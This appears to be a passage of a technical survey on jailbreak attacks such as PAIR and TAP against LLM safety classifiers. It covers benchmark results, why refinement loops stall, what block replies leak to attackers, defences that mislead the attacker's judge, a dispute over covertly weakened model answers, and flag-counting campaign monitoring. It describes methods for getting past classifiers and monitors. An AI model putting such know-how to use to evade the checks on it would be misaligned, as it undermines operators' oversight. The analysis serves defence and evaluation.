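The researchers also adapted PAIR so that it had to get past both the model and the classifier. The loop ended only when the classifier under test labelled the exchange safe and a second classifier, which they had built, labelled it harmful. The study let attackers see the classifiers' instructions, which ordinary users cannot, and limited each attack to $2,000 worth of queries.

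The researchers built their exchange classifier, CoT-4o, from GPT-4o. It separates the conversation from its own instructions so that text in the conversation cannot easily pass for an instruction. It then reasons through a checklist and blocks the answer if any item is positive or if its reasoning departs from the expected format. The researchers compared it with five existing classifiers. Two were versions of Llama Guard 2, with shorter and longer instructions, and three were output classifiers from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests and attacks.

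To evaluate attacks on classifiers, the researchers took the successful jailbreak that the classifier had rated least harmful and lowered the threshold until the classifier would have caught it. They then measured the share of harmless requests from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, that the classifier would refuse at that threshold. They considered a classifier breached if this share exceeded 5%. They did not report a success rate, because a classifier with a low enough threshold stops everything. This measure depends only on the successful jailbreak with the lowest score. If a classifier gives 19 jailbreaks a score of 0.9 and a twentieth a score of 0.02, the threshold has to drop to 0.02.

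| Classifier | Harmless requests refused to stop PAIR | Harmless requests refused to stop the most damaging other attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short instructions | 5.83% | 38.26% |
| Llama Guard 2, full instructions | 6.45% | 36.52% |
| HarmBench, on Mistral 7B | 0.35% | 100% |
| HarmBench, on Llama 2 13B | 0.25% | 65.09% |
| HarmBench, on GPT-4o | 0% | 100% |
| CoT-4o | 0.12% | 100% |

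PAIR pushed both versions of Llama Guard 2 just over the 5% line but left the other four classifiers far below it. All six failed against at least one other attack. The other attacks included 321 known jailbreaks, prompts that the researchers wrote by hand, and a different kind of automated search. CoT-4o's 100% comes from a single known jailbreak that consistently got through. CoT-4o gives only a yes or no verdict, so it has no threshold to lower, and the measure treats it as refusing everything.

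The HarmBench classifier running on GPT-4o scored perfectly against PAIR, but this may overstate its robustness. The classifier and CoT-4o use the same model, and PAIR could register a success only where the two disagreed. If they share blind spots, PAIR may have obtained harmful answers that neither recognised.

In Wang and colleagues' tests against models with no classifier, PAIR did best on GPT-4o, where it succeeded in 2.06% of attempts. Mehrotra and colleagues had earlier measured 78% on the same model, but the two figures are closer than they look. Wang and colleagues counted successful attempts, by a much stricter standard, while Mehrotra and colleagues counted requests with at least one success. If attempts were independent, a 2.06% chance per attempt would give at least one success in 90 attempts about 85% of the time. Attempts are not independent, so the 85% is only illustrative.

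Adaptation helped the attacker. The 321 known jailbreaks worked only on the GPT-3.5 models, while PAIR drew at least one harmful answer from every safety-trained model except Claude 3 Sonnet. PAIR lost this advantage when the researchers trained three versions of GPT-3.5 to refuse known jailbreaks. CoT-4o had flagged 338 of the original model's answers to PAIR, but it flagged only one from the three retrained models combined, and that was a false alarm. The researchers were not surprised, because PAIR's prompts resemble the jailbreaks in the training data. Hand-written prompts still drew harmful answers from all three retrained models, in 10%, 50% and 60% of tries.

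The same contrast appeared with CoT-4o. The researchers ran thousands of PAIR attempts in total against the model and CoT-4o, read the most suspicious results, and found no breach. People invited to try on a web page found six working attacks in just over 3,000 attempts.

### Twenty attacks and nine defences under one protocol

Results are hard to compare across papers when each uses its own requests, budgets and judge. For a more even comparison, Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran 20 attacks and nine defences through one protocol. The results are in a 2026 revision of the paper. They used 100 harmful requests and 11 target models. The researchers reached six of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, through companies' online services. The other five were small models with public weights. Each attack targeted the model and its defence as a single system, so iterative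 attacks received the defended replies while they searched. The main judge was GPT-4.1-mini, which read only the answer.

The table compares two refinement loops with GPTFUZZER, which uses a model to rewrite existing jailbreaks, and with no attack. The defended figures are averages over every defence compatible with the model, five for the hosted models and nine for the open ones.

| Attack | Hosted models, undefended | Hosted models, defended | Open models, undefended | Open models, defended |
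|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10.3% | not listed | 36.0% | not listed |
| PAIR | 10.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% | 15.5% |
| TAP | 20.5% | 10.0% | 32.2% | 20.2% |
| GPTFUZZER | 43.0% | 20.5% | 84.6% | 47.5% |

The defences roughly halved the success of both loops on the hosted models, but even without them PAIR's 10.0% was no better than asking the question plainly. Against the open models, PAIR did worse than a plain request. It may have done poorly because it made so few queries. PAIR's code logged an average of 1.0 calls per request, while TAP's logged 8.3 against the hosted models. The researchers warn that different methods count calls differently, but if PAIR's figure is right, it usually sent one prompt and never revised it, so this experiment provides very little evidence about how well PAIR's refinement works against a defence.

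TAP also ran on a smaller scale than in the original paper, with a maximum depth of five instead of ten and two variants per prompt instead of four. The strongest attack against the defended hosted models used a single prompt per request, with no attacker model, and succeeded 29.8% of the time.

Two of the defences were an input filter and an output filter. Across all 16 attacks that work on hosted models, the input filter reduced the average success rate from 26.6% to 9.9%, and the output filter reduced it from 26.5% to 2.7%. On the open models, a set of 20 attacks succeeded 37.9% of the time without either filter, 7.4% with the input filter and 2.5% with the output filter.

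These results are less impressive because the filters also made the models unusable. The researchers tested the same filters on ordinary prompts, including 100 multiple-choice questions and 200 open-ended tasks. Without a filter, the hosted models answered 89.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Accuracy fell by 60.6 percentage points to 28.6% with the output filter and by 69.0 points to 20.2% with the input filter, about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options. On FollowBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, scores dropped by 71.5 points with the output filter and 86.1 with the input filter.

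Both filters combine a short list of forbidden words with a check for phrases typical of refusals, and neither is a trained classifier. By default, each may block any text that lacks a refusal phrase. Such a filter stops jailbreaks mainly by blocking answers in general. Wang and colleagues had already ruled out this kind of success by requiring a defence to preserve the model's other abilities, since otherwise a model that always returned an empty reply would count as well defended.

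PrimeGuard, a defence that routes each request according to its apparent intent and risk, is a better guide to what a real classifier might do. On the open models it reduced attack success from 37.9% to 6.9%, slightly lower than the input filter did. It lowered multiple-choice accuracy by only 4.0 points but the FollowBench score by 11.7, so even this defence would annoy users. Anthropic's production classifiers refuse well under 1% of traffic, so they are a very different obstacle from any defence in this comparison.

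Hong and colleagues also showed how much an attack's measured success can depend on the judge. They scored 97 saved answers from one attack twice with HarmBench's judge. It labelled 92.8% of them harmful when given the disguised prompt as the description of the harmful behaviour, and 6.2% when given the original request. The main judge, which sees only the answer, labelled 43.3% harmful. No human checked which figure was most accurate. Choosing a different judge might therefore change the measured success rate by more than adding a classifier that appears to halve it.

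### Newer classifiers

New defences are still often tested against TAP. In *DARWIN* (2026), which presents both a new attacker and a new classifier, TAP succeeded on 58.7% of HarmBench requests against one classifier, with 42.2 queries on average, and on 44.2% against another, with 50.0 queries. Both rates were about three points lower on a second set of requests, AdvBench, so TAP's success rate varied far more between classifiers than between request sets.

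The classifier results are reported separately from the chat model results and lack the harmfulness score that the chat models' answers received, which suggests that success against a classifier means getting a text past it, not obtaining a harmful answer. If so, the figures are an upper bound on success against a guarded deployment. TAP succeeded on 52.7% of the same requests against DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone. If a deployment combined that model with the stricter of the two classifiers, a single prompt would have to beat both, so TAP with the same budget should succeed on at most 44.2% of requests, and probably fewer.

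An attacker that adapts to the whole system can still succeed often against a guarded model. In *Red-TTT* (2026), such an attacker succeeded on 77.5% of requests against Llama 3 8B alone and on 59.0% to 63.0% when an input classifier guarded the model, depending on which of three classifiers was used.

### Why the loop stalls

A refinement loop improves its prompts by comparing their scores, so it works only if some prompts score higher than others. With the settings that Mehrotra and colleagues used, once the tree is full, each round of TAP starts from ten prompts and writes four variants of each, which makes 40 new prompts. TAP drops the irrelevant ones, sends the rest to the target, scores the replies, and keeps the ten best prompts. If one reply is a partial answer that scores 4 and the others are refusals that score 1, TAP keeps the prompt that drew the partial answer, and the next round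 writes variants of it.

If a classifier blocks all 40 prompts, they all get the same apology and the same score. TAP breaks ties arbitrarily, so the ten prompts it keeps are a random draw, and the next round starts no closer to a jailbreak. The attacker model can still vary its wording and may find a prompt that passes, but only by chance, because identical replies and scores don't show which prompts are worth refining. PAIR has the same problem, since each of its conversations would contain only failed prompts, identical replies and identical scores.

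A model's own refusals usually reveal more than a classifier's block, because they vary with the prompt and may show which part of a request caused the refusal. This helps explain why TAP did so well against the first Llama Guard, which missed so many harmful answers that the attacker model often saw real replies and could learn from them. A more accurate classifier blocks the replies that would have taught the attacker most. The attacker can still tell a block from an answer, though, and the UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that a search can use even that difference.

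Loops also drift from their goal, because the easiest way for the attacker model to get an answer from the target is to ask for something else. TAP's evaluator model discards prompts that no longer ask for the original information. Mehrotra and colleagues tested this check by removing it in an attack on GPT-4 Turbo, which had no classifier guarding it. The success rate fell from 84% to 72%, and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. They suggested that off-topic prompts had filled the ten available places and pushed out the relevant ones.

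A classifier should make this drift worse, because a prompt that has lost its harmful purpose passes easily, and its harmless answer may score slightly higher than a blocked prompt. The loop then builds on the harmless prompt. PAIR has no equivalent of TAP's relevance check, and a 2025 study found that PAIR gained almost nothing after its third round and drifted from its original goal.

Giving the attacker more rounds does not help much. In another test by Mehrotra and colleagues, TAP wrote only one variant per prompt, so the tree became a single line of revisions, and the researchers repeated the whole search up to 40 times. This version had a 48% success rate against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 84% for the full method, and used more queries. Trying several directions and dropping the bad ones worked better than repeatedly revising one prompt, even though no classifier was hiding the replies.

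### What a failed attack proves

When an attack fails against a classifier, the natural conclusion is that the classifier is robust. Whether that follows depends first on the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then n failures in a row are not surprising enough to rule p out as long as (1 − p)^n is at least 5%, which holds when

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

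After 90 failed attempts, PAIR's full budget for one request, the true success rate per attempt could still be as high as 3.3%. After 3,000 failures it could still be as high as 0.1%, and at that rate an attacker who made another 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean test result is therefore reassuring mainly about attackers who make far fewer attempts than the testers did.

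The calculation also assumes that future attackers resemble the one in the test, and this is the weaker assumption. How well a refinement loop works depends on the model that writes its prompts. Hong and colleagues tested another attack, which relies on a helper model, against the open model Qwen3-8B and changed only the helper. Vicuna-13B, an old model with little refusal training, succeeded on 61% of requests. GPT-5.2, which is far more capable, succeeded on 42%, partly because it refused to help with 14% of them. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 27% as its own attacker. The helpers also succeeded on different requests, so someone who used all four and kept the best result would have reached 88%, about twice what a tester using only GPT-5.2 would have reported.

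Testers sometimes save effort by replaying jailbreaks that worked on another system, which is an even weaker test. Mehrotra and colleagues took 42 requests for which TAP had jailbroken GPT-4 Turbo and sent the same prompts to Claude 3 Opus. Six worked, or 14%. When TAP attacked Opus directly, it succeeded on 60% of requests. Neither test involved a classifier, but replaying prompts against one has the same drawback, because the prompts aren't adapted to the defence.

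The choice of attack can matter even more than the effort put into it. A study of classifier pipelines at the AAAI 2026 conference found that a standard black-box attack scored 0%, while an attack designed for the pipeline scored 71%. Similarly, four of Wang and colleagues' six classifiers withstood PAIR, but other attacks broke all four.

PAIR's failures in that study are still somewhat informative, because the same attack, under the same rules, did breach both versions of Llama Guard 2. Before drawing conclusions from a failure, testers should at least show that the attack works on the model without its classifier, and preferably on a weaker classifier too. The PAIR runs by Hong and colleagues would not meet this requirement, because PAIR did no better than plain requests when there was no defence, but their TAP runs would, because TAP succeeded twice as often as plain requests on the hosted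 models.

Testers can also report a failed attack in terms of cost, instead of recording a pass for the target. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares chat services by the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak through random combinations of known techniques. Where the search found none, the leaderboard gives a statistical lower bound on that cost. It also compares the random search with combinations that experts chose, so readers can see how much the cost depends on who is searching.

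## What a blocked request tells the attacker

An attacker who refines prompts based on the replies stops making progress when every prompt gets the same reply. The company that operates the deployment decides much of what the replies contain, so it has some control over how fast an attacker can learn. But honest users whose requests a classifier flagged by mistake get the same replies, and information that helps them often helps the attacker too.

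Information theory uses bits to measure how much a reply reveals. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and much less if the answer given was nearly certain.

### What each kind of reply gives away

| Reply | What an attacker learns | What an honest user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | The prompt passed every check, and the text shows how close it came to the goal | The answer |
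| The model's own refusal | The prompt reached the model, and the wording may show what the model objected to | Often an explanation, and a chance to rephrase |
| Block notice | A classifier flagged the exchange, and sometimes on what subject | Grounds for reporting a mistake |
| Answer cut off midway | The opening passed and the continuation did not | An incomplete answer |
| Fallback with notice | The same as from a block notice | A usable answer from a model the user can identify |
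| Fallback without notice | Nothing certain, though a drop in quality is a hint | A weaker answer that looks like the stronger model's |
| Numerical score | How close the text came to passing, even if the classifier blocked it | Little, unless the user is a developer choosing a threshold |

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers on handling blocked requests, describes what one company now reveals. When a classifier declines a request sent through the API (the interface through which other software uses the model), the response carries a marker for a classifier refusal. The marker distinguishes the block from a refusal that the model writes itself, which arrives as ordinary text. The response usually also lists one of five policy areas: cyber harm, biological harm, building competing AI models, extracting the model's internal reasoning, or a general category for everything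 else. It also includes a short explanation.

Naming the policy area gives the attacker at most 2.6 bits, because there are only six possible outcomes (five names and an occasional blank). It usually gives less, because attackers already know which subject they asked about. The name is more informative when the attacker has disguised the subject, because it shows whether the classifier recognised it anyway.

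How much a block reveals can depend on how the answer is delivered. When a classifier stops a streaming answer, Anthropic advises developers to discard the part already shown, but an attacker can keep it. If the developer has set up a fallback and is not streaming, the API returns the fallback model's reply without the partial answer.

### Why a score is worth more than a yes or no

A verdict of "blocked" or "allowed" gives the attacker at most one bit of information. If a classifier blocks 99 of every 100 attempts, the average verdict gives only about 0.08 bits, because the attacker could have predicted nearly every verdict.

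A score between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, has 101 possible values and could carry up to 6.7 bits. Much of that information is useless to an attacker, but scores let one rank failed prompts. Suppose a classifier blocks everything above 0.5 and scores three prompts at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.85. The verdicts are identical, but an attacker who also sees the scores knows that the third prompt came closest to passing.

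Some moderation services return scores because developers need to choose their own thresholds. Developers can use the scores internally, so ordinary users lose almost nothing if the product hides them. Hiding scores protects less if the deployment relies on a publicly available classifier such as Llama Guard, because anyone can run that classifier and read its scores.

Knowing only whether each request was blocked can be enough for an attacker to get past a classifier. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, February 2026) reports that an automated attack with only this information succeeded against two deployed classifier systems. It concludes that operators need to monitor across requests as well as check each one. Hiding scores and reasons can therefore make an attack slower and more expensive, but an operator cannot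 count on it to stop one.

### How the leak sets the number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tried to quantify the slowdown with a formula in *Bits Leaked per Query*. In their notation, Z is the reply and T is the fact the attacker wants to know, which in a jailbreak is whether the attack succeeds. The mutual information I(Z;T) is the average number of bits by which seeing the reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T.

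The argument has three steps. If no single query can leak more than I bits, then N queries leak at most N · I bits. To be wrong with a probability of at most ε, the attacker needs about log₂(1/ε) bits. The number of queries must therefore satisfy

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I.

For an error rate ε of 1%, log₂(1/ε) is 6.64 bits, so an attacker would need about 664 queries if each reply leaked 0.01 bits, and about 133 if each leaked 0.05 bits.

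Halving a small leak roughly doubles the number of queries an attacker needs, as the formula predicts, but the formula can overstate the number itself. A reply that leaked a full bit would settle a yes-or-no question immediately, yet the formula would require seven queries. The same can happen when the leak is small. Suppose each reply is yes or no, and yes comes up 56% of the time if some fact is true and 44% of the time if it is false. Each reply then leaks about 0.01 bits. An attacker who keeps querying until one answer is 20 ahead of the other will be right about 99% of the time, after an average of about 160 replies, a quarter of what the formula requires.

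An attacker usually has to find something among many possibilities, and Kaneko and Baldwin give a second bound for that case. If there are K equally likely possibilities,

N ≥ ((1 − ε) · log₂K − 1) / I.

To identify one of a million possibilities with a 1% error rate, the attacker needs about 18.7 bits of information. That takes about 1,870 queries if each reply reveals 0.01 bits, but only 19 if each reveals one bit, as in the game of twenty questions.

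*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) has a simpler way to calculate the minimum number of queries an attacker needs to extract confidential data from a company's AI system. It divides the number of bits in the secret by the number leaked per answer. At 0.05 bits per answer, a yes-or-no secret takes at least 20 queries and a random 128-bit password at least 2,560.

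Kaneko and Baldwin compared their formula with real attacks on seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. The attacks tried to jailbreak the model, extract its hidden instructions, or recover text that the researchers had made it forget. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the probabilities the model gave to its words needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen.

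Doubling the leaked information roughly halved the number of queries that attacks needed if they adapted to the replies, as PAIR does. Attacks that only paraphrased the same request showed no such pattern.

These attacks targeted models without separate safety classifiers, and the researchers counted a jailbreak as successful if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the reply, whether or not the reply was useful in practice. The figures of a thousand, a hundred and a few dozen therefore do not carry over to a guarded deployment. The inverse relation between the information each reply leaks and the number of queries needed is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the mathematics. For an operator, halving what each reply leaks therefore slows a learning attacker about as much as halving the number of requests the attacker can send.

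### Saying less, and what it costs

The simplest way to reveal less is to send the same message for every refusal, whether it came from the model, the input classifier or the output classifier, so that the attacker can't tell which safeguard to work on. The timing has to match too, because an input classifier can block a request before the model has written anything. Kaneko and Baldwin mention response times among the signals that can speed up an attack. Hiding the difference requires delaying the faster refusals, so users wait longer for them.

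A standard message also leaves out the reason for the block, which hurts honest users more than the delay does. Anthropic's API uses the policy area to decide which model should answer instead, and developers can use it to find mistakes in their own software. For example, asking the model to fill in a "reasoning" field can set off the classifier that protects its internal reasoning. Anthropic advises changing the prompt in that case, because there is no recommended fallback model. Without a named reason, the developer would see only a request that keeps failing.

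Operators can also hold back an answer until the classifier has checked all of it, so the attacker can't see where a blocked answer stopped. The average answer in Anthropic's 2025 sample was about 600 tokens. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, the user would wait 12 seconds before seeing any text. Operators can delay the penalty too, by letting suspicious requests through and suspending the account later. The attacker then has trouble working out which request caused the suspension, but may already have a harmful answer.

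Falling back to a weaker model can reduce what an attacker learns from a block, even when the operator announces the fallback. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, Anthropic's API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model. The stronger model's classifiers don't check those requests, so the attacker gets no new verdicts from them. This routing applies only to requests that allow fallback, and Anthropic says its purpose is to avoid paying for attempts that would predictably fail. An attacker can start a new conversation but loses the context built up in the old one.

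### Replies that mislead the attacker's judge

Operators can also give the attacker false information. A refinement loop depends on a judge, and judges make mistakes. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, built a defence called ProAct that exploits those mistakes. It tries to produce replies that the attacker's judge will accept as a successful jailbreak although they contain nothing harmful. If J(r) is 1 when the judge accepts reply r, and H(r) is 1 when the reply is really harmful, the defence tries to make

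J(r) · (1 − H(r))

equal to 1 as often as possible. The loop then stops, because the attacker believes it has succeeded.

ProAct works in three steps:

1. One model checks whether the target has refused a request, and if so, summarises its topic in a few words.
2. Another model uses the summary to write a fake success, such as a string of meaningless code presented as encoded instructions. It never sees the original request, which reduces the risk that it will write something harmful.
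3. A third model plays the part of the attacker's judge. If it isn't fooled, its reasons go back to the second model, which tries again.

The researchers tested ProAct on six models with four sets of harmful requests and four attacks. Besides PAIR and TAP, they used DAGR, which searches for varied prompts, and X-Teaming, in which several models cooperate to attack over a whole conversation. The table gives average success rates over the 24 combinations of model and request set.

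| Attack | Without ProAct | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34% | 1% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% |
| DAGR | 78% | 21% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% |

In the best case, ProAct cut TAP's success rate from 94% to zero. Against X-Teaming, the strongest attack, it only halved the average success rate.

Combining ProAct with a separate output filter, as tested on GPT-4.1-mini, is closer to a guarded deployment. Adding ProAct to the filter reduced X-Teaming's average success rate from 15% to under 1%, but DAGR's only from 46% to 37%. In principle, the filter has to catch the attacker only once when combined with ProAct, because a fake success may end the attack. A filter that returns an ordinary refusal has to catch every later attempt too.

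Zhao and colleagues argue that ordinary refusals help attackers, citing a test of PAIR against an input filter. Among 100 attacks, 12 had succeeded by the first round, 26 by the second, 36 by the third, 80 by the fourth and all 100 by the fifth. The sample contained only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the final 100% doesn't measure how often PAIR succeeds. If every round had the same chance of success, the first would have produced the most successes, but 44 of the 100 came in the fourth. Later prompts were evidently better, although the test doesn't show that the refusals improved them. The result also fits poorly with the earlier finding that PAIR gains almost nothing after its third round.

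The attacks in these experiments were not designed to account for fake replies. An attacker who knows about the defence has a reason to check apparent successes more carefully, and a fake reply will not fool a person who reads it and understands the subject. A stronger automated judge did not help much, however. GPT-5 gave the fake replies an average score of 4.52 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means a full and detailed harmful answer.

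Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct did not reduce usefulness, based on unchanged scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions. IFEval's requests are harmless and give a model little reason to refuse, so they rarely trigger ProAct, which acts only after a refusal. The people at risk are honest users whom the model refuses by mistake, such as a chemistry student who would receive meaningless code and an assurance that it contained the answer. ProAct adds little computation for ordinary traffic, about 374 tokens read and three written per request, but about 1,480 read and 810 written for each malicious request.

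In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) mislead the judge without giving the user false content. Their system rewrites each of the model's replies to sound more or less harmful, and a separate check rejects any rewrite that changes the meaning. To train the rewriter, they made pairs of replies that had the same meaning but received different probabilities of being unsafe from Llama Guard.

This works because many multi-turn attacks move to the next step only when the judge's score beats the best score so far. Suppose a harmless first reply deserves a 2 but the rewritten version scores 4. Later replies that score 3 and 4 then look like no progress, and the attacker uses up its attempts revising prompts that were working. In a test on GPT-4o, rewriting only the first reply substantially reduced X-Teaming's success rate.

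D-Judge blocks nothing, so if the model writes a harmful answer, the rewritten version is harmful too. It also rewrites replies to all users, not only suspected attackers. Honest users get answers worded to influence a judge they aren't using, and the operator has to run another model on every reply.

### The dispute over notice at Fable 5's launch

How much to tell users became a public dispute in June 2026. When Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic told users whenever its cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation classifiers sent a request to Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, which Anthropic wrote for developers, the API also reported which classifier had declined a request.

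Requests about building advanced AI models were treated differently. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, quotes the relevant passage of the system card, Anthropic's document on the model's safety. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations, without telling users. The answer still came from Fable 5, unlike in a silent fallback, but users again could not know that they were getting less than the model's best.

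Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic expected the covert limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics were angrier about the secrecy than the scale. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the practice "shockingly hostile". Interconnects argued that researchers could no longer trust the model in their own field, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier as it did for biology. Users who don't know that a classifier has intervened may blame their own idea when an experiment fails, instead of rephrasing the request, complaining or switching to another model.

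*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement giving Anthropic's case for invisible safeguards. According to the statement, attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. An invisible safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, so it interferes with fewer harmless requests and can be ready sooner. On this argument, telling users when a request is blocked also makes things worse for honest users, because a safeguard that attackers can study needs a wider safety margin.

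The argument is sound as far as it goes, and the Institute's finding supports it, since its attack relied on visible flags. But most flags can fall on honest people. In the earlier example of a service with 500 flags a day and 10 harmful exchanges, silence would mislead at least 490 honest users to withhold information from 10 attackers. Anthropic had also chosen to notify users in biology and cybersecurity, where a successful attack could do the most damage, while admitting in the system card that it was uncertain how severe the risks of faster AI development were. It is hard to see why secrecy was necessary only in the area where the company was less sure of the danger.

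Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the launch and apologised. Flagged requests about AI development would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and Fortune (2026) reported that the API would return a reason. The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

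The visible safeguard seems to have become fairly precise since then. Anthropic now bills for blocked requests in AI development, as it does in biology and the extraction of internal reasoning, even when there was no output. It says it chose these categories because it measured few false alarms in them as of September 2026. Attackers in these categories still learn that a classifier has flagged them, but they pay for each blocked request. Blocked cybersecurity requests remain free when there was no output, although they count towards the customer's request limit.

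## Detecting an attack from many requests

A safety classifier checks one exchange at a time, and a refinement loop succeeds once a single prompt passes. By then, it has usually sent many others that the classifiers flagged. An operator who looks at all the requests together may recognise the attack even if the last request seemed harmless. The UK AI Security Institute recommended this approach, called campaign monitoring, after its own attack on deployed classifiers.

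### What an operator can count

The simplest method is to count the flags on each account. Near-duplicate requests are another sign, because an attacker model's revisions tend to be similar. Software can convert each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then count how many of an account's requests fall into one tight group. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Hundreds of these variations from one account are suspicious even though each may look unremarkable.

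Neither count proves an attack. Honest users often rephrase and retry a question that the classifier blocked by mistake, and a badly written program may resend the same request for hours.

Operators can also link accounts that share payment details, network addresses or distinctive text. In a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) assigns Generative Threat Group labels to the actors it catches abusing its models. When operators track the actor instead of the account, evidence from an old account still counts after the actor opens a new one.

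When a count crosses a threshold, the operator can have a person review the account, limit how fast it can send requests (throttling), suspend it, or retrain the classifier on the new attempts. Throttling slows an honest user a little, but a wrongful suspension can stop a business from working. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 of the bans, or 3%. These figures cover all kinds of bans, and the low share could mean that few bans were mistaken or that reviewers seldom changed their minds.

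### Five flags

Suppose an operator reviews every account that collects five flags. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of this for an honest account, provided that its flags are rare and independent of one another. If λ is the expected number of flags,

P(at least 5) = 1 − e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24).

At the 0.05% flag rate from Anthropic's December 2025 trial, an honest account that sends 1,000 requests would get 0.5 flags on average and have about a 0.02% chance of reaching five. Among a million such accounts, about 170 would reach five flags and be false alarms. The million accounts would produce about 500,000 flags in total, so reviewing only accounts that reach five avoids almost all of the review work. If the classifier flags half the prompts in a refinement loop, the loop reaches five flags after ten requests on average, far fewer than PAIR's limit of 90.

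The rule works less well with a wide safety margin. *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with safety limits* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the model handed requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If the rate were 5%, an honest user would expect one flagged session in 20 and would have about a 0.4% chance of reaching five, which is about 3,700 false alarms per million users. The Poisson formula is less accurate when flags are this common. The exact probability is 0.26%, but both figures are more than ten times the rate in the first example.

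The table applies the formula to these cases and two others: a specialist whose work often triggers the classifier and a loop that disguises its prompts well.

| Account | Chance of a flag | Expected flags | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user, 1,000 requests | 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| Honest user, wide margin, 20 sessions | 5% | 1 | 0.4% |
| Honest specialist, 1,000 requests | 1% | 10 | 97% |
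| Loop, 20 requests | 50% | 10 | 97% |
| Well-disguised loop, 90 requests | 5% | 4.5 | 47% |

The rule therefore catches clumsy attackers more reliably than skilled ones, and it also wrongly flags honest specialists. These false alarms cluster in occupations such as security testing, so the figure of 170 per million is an underestimate.

Suppose that 1% of the million accounts belong to specialists with a 1% flag rate, and that everyone else's rate is just low enough to keep the average at 0.05%. About 9,700 of the 10,000 specialists would reach five flags, along with about 60 of the other users. False alarms would rise from 170 to nearly 9,800. Raising the limit to eight flags would eliminate nearly all the false alarms from other users, but 78% of the specialists would still reach it.

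The specialist and the loop have the same chance of reaching five flags, but the specialist's ten flags are spread over 1,000 requests, while the loop's occur within 20. An operator who also considers the share of requests flagged can usually tell the two apart. However, a security tester who spends an afternoon retrying one blocked task looks very much like a loop.

Reducing a classifier's false alarms lowers an honest user's chance of reaching the flag limit by a much larger factor. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that, with Fable 5.1, some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. If the 5% rate in the wide-margin example fell by the same proportion, to 2%, the chance of five flags in 20 sessions would fall about sixtyfold, from about 0.4% to 0.006%, because an honest user reaches the limit only after five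 separate false alarms.

### Keeping every request for 30 days

An operator can count flags using only a record of the classifier's verdicts. Finding out whether an attack succeeded also requires records of unflagged requests, because the prompt that got through was not flagged. An operator who keeps only flagged requests might know that an account was attacking but not what it obtained or how.

Many of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic analysed their prompts and the model's responses and then discarded them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that all prompts and responses for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, be stored for 30 days. The rule applies on every platform that offers the models. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

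Besides best-of-N jailbreaking, Anthropic gave espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that shows up only across many requests. It also expected stored data to help it reduce false alarms, according to Tarre. Stolen credentials are another reason to look across requests. A thief using a company's API key sends requests that may each look ordinary, and the company may be the victim. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, says that Anthropic had seen such attacks and had caught several of them only by looking across many requests.

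The same document describes a failure that shows why stored text can matter more than stored flags. From May 2025 to April 2026, the outside firms that supply Anthropic with human feedback used its models without the classifiers that block biological requests. About 50,000 people took part, in some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of their flags, so a flag count would have shown nothing wrong for eleven months. Anthropic still had transcripts, so it later ran a newer model over them. Apart from authorised testing, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this gap as the most serious matter in the report.

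By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags the content, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records each access. After 30 days the system deletes the data unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

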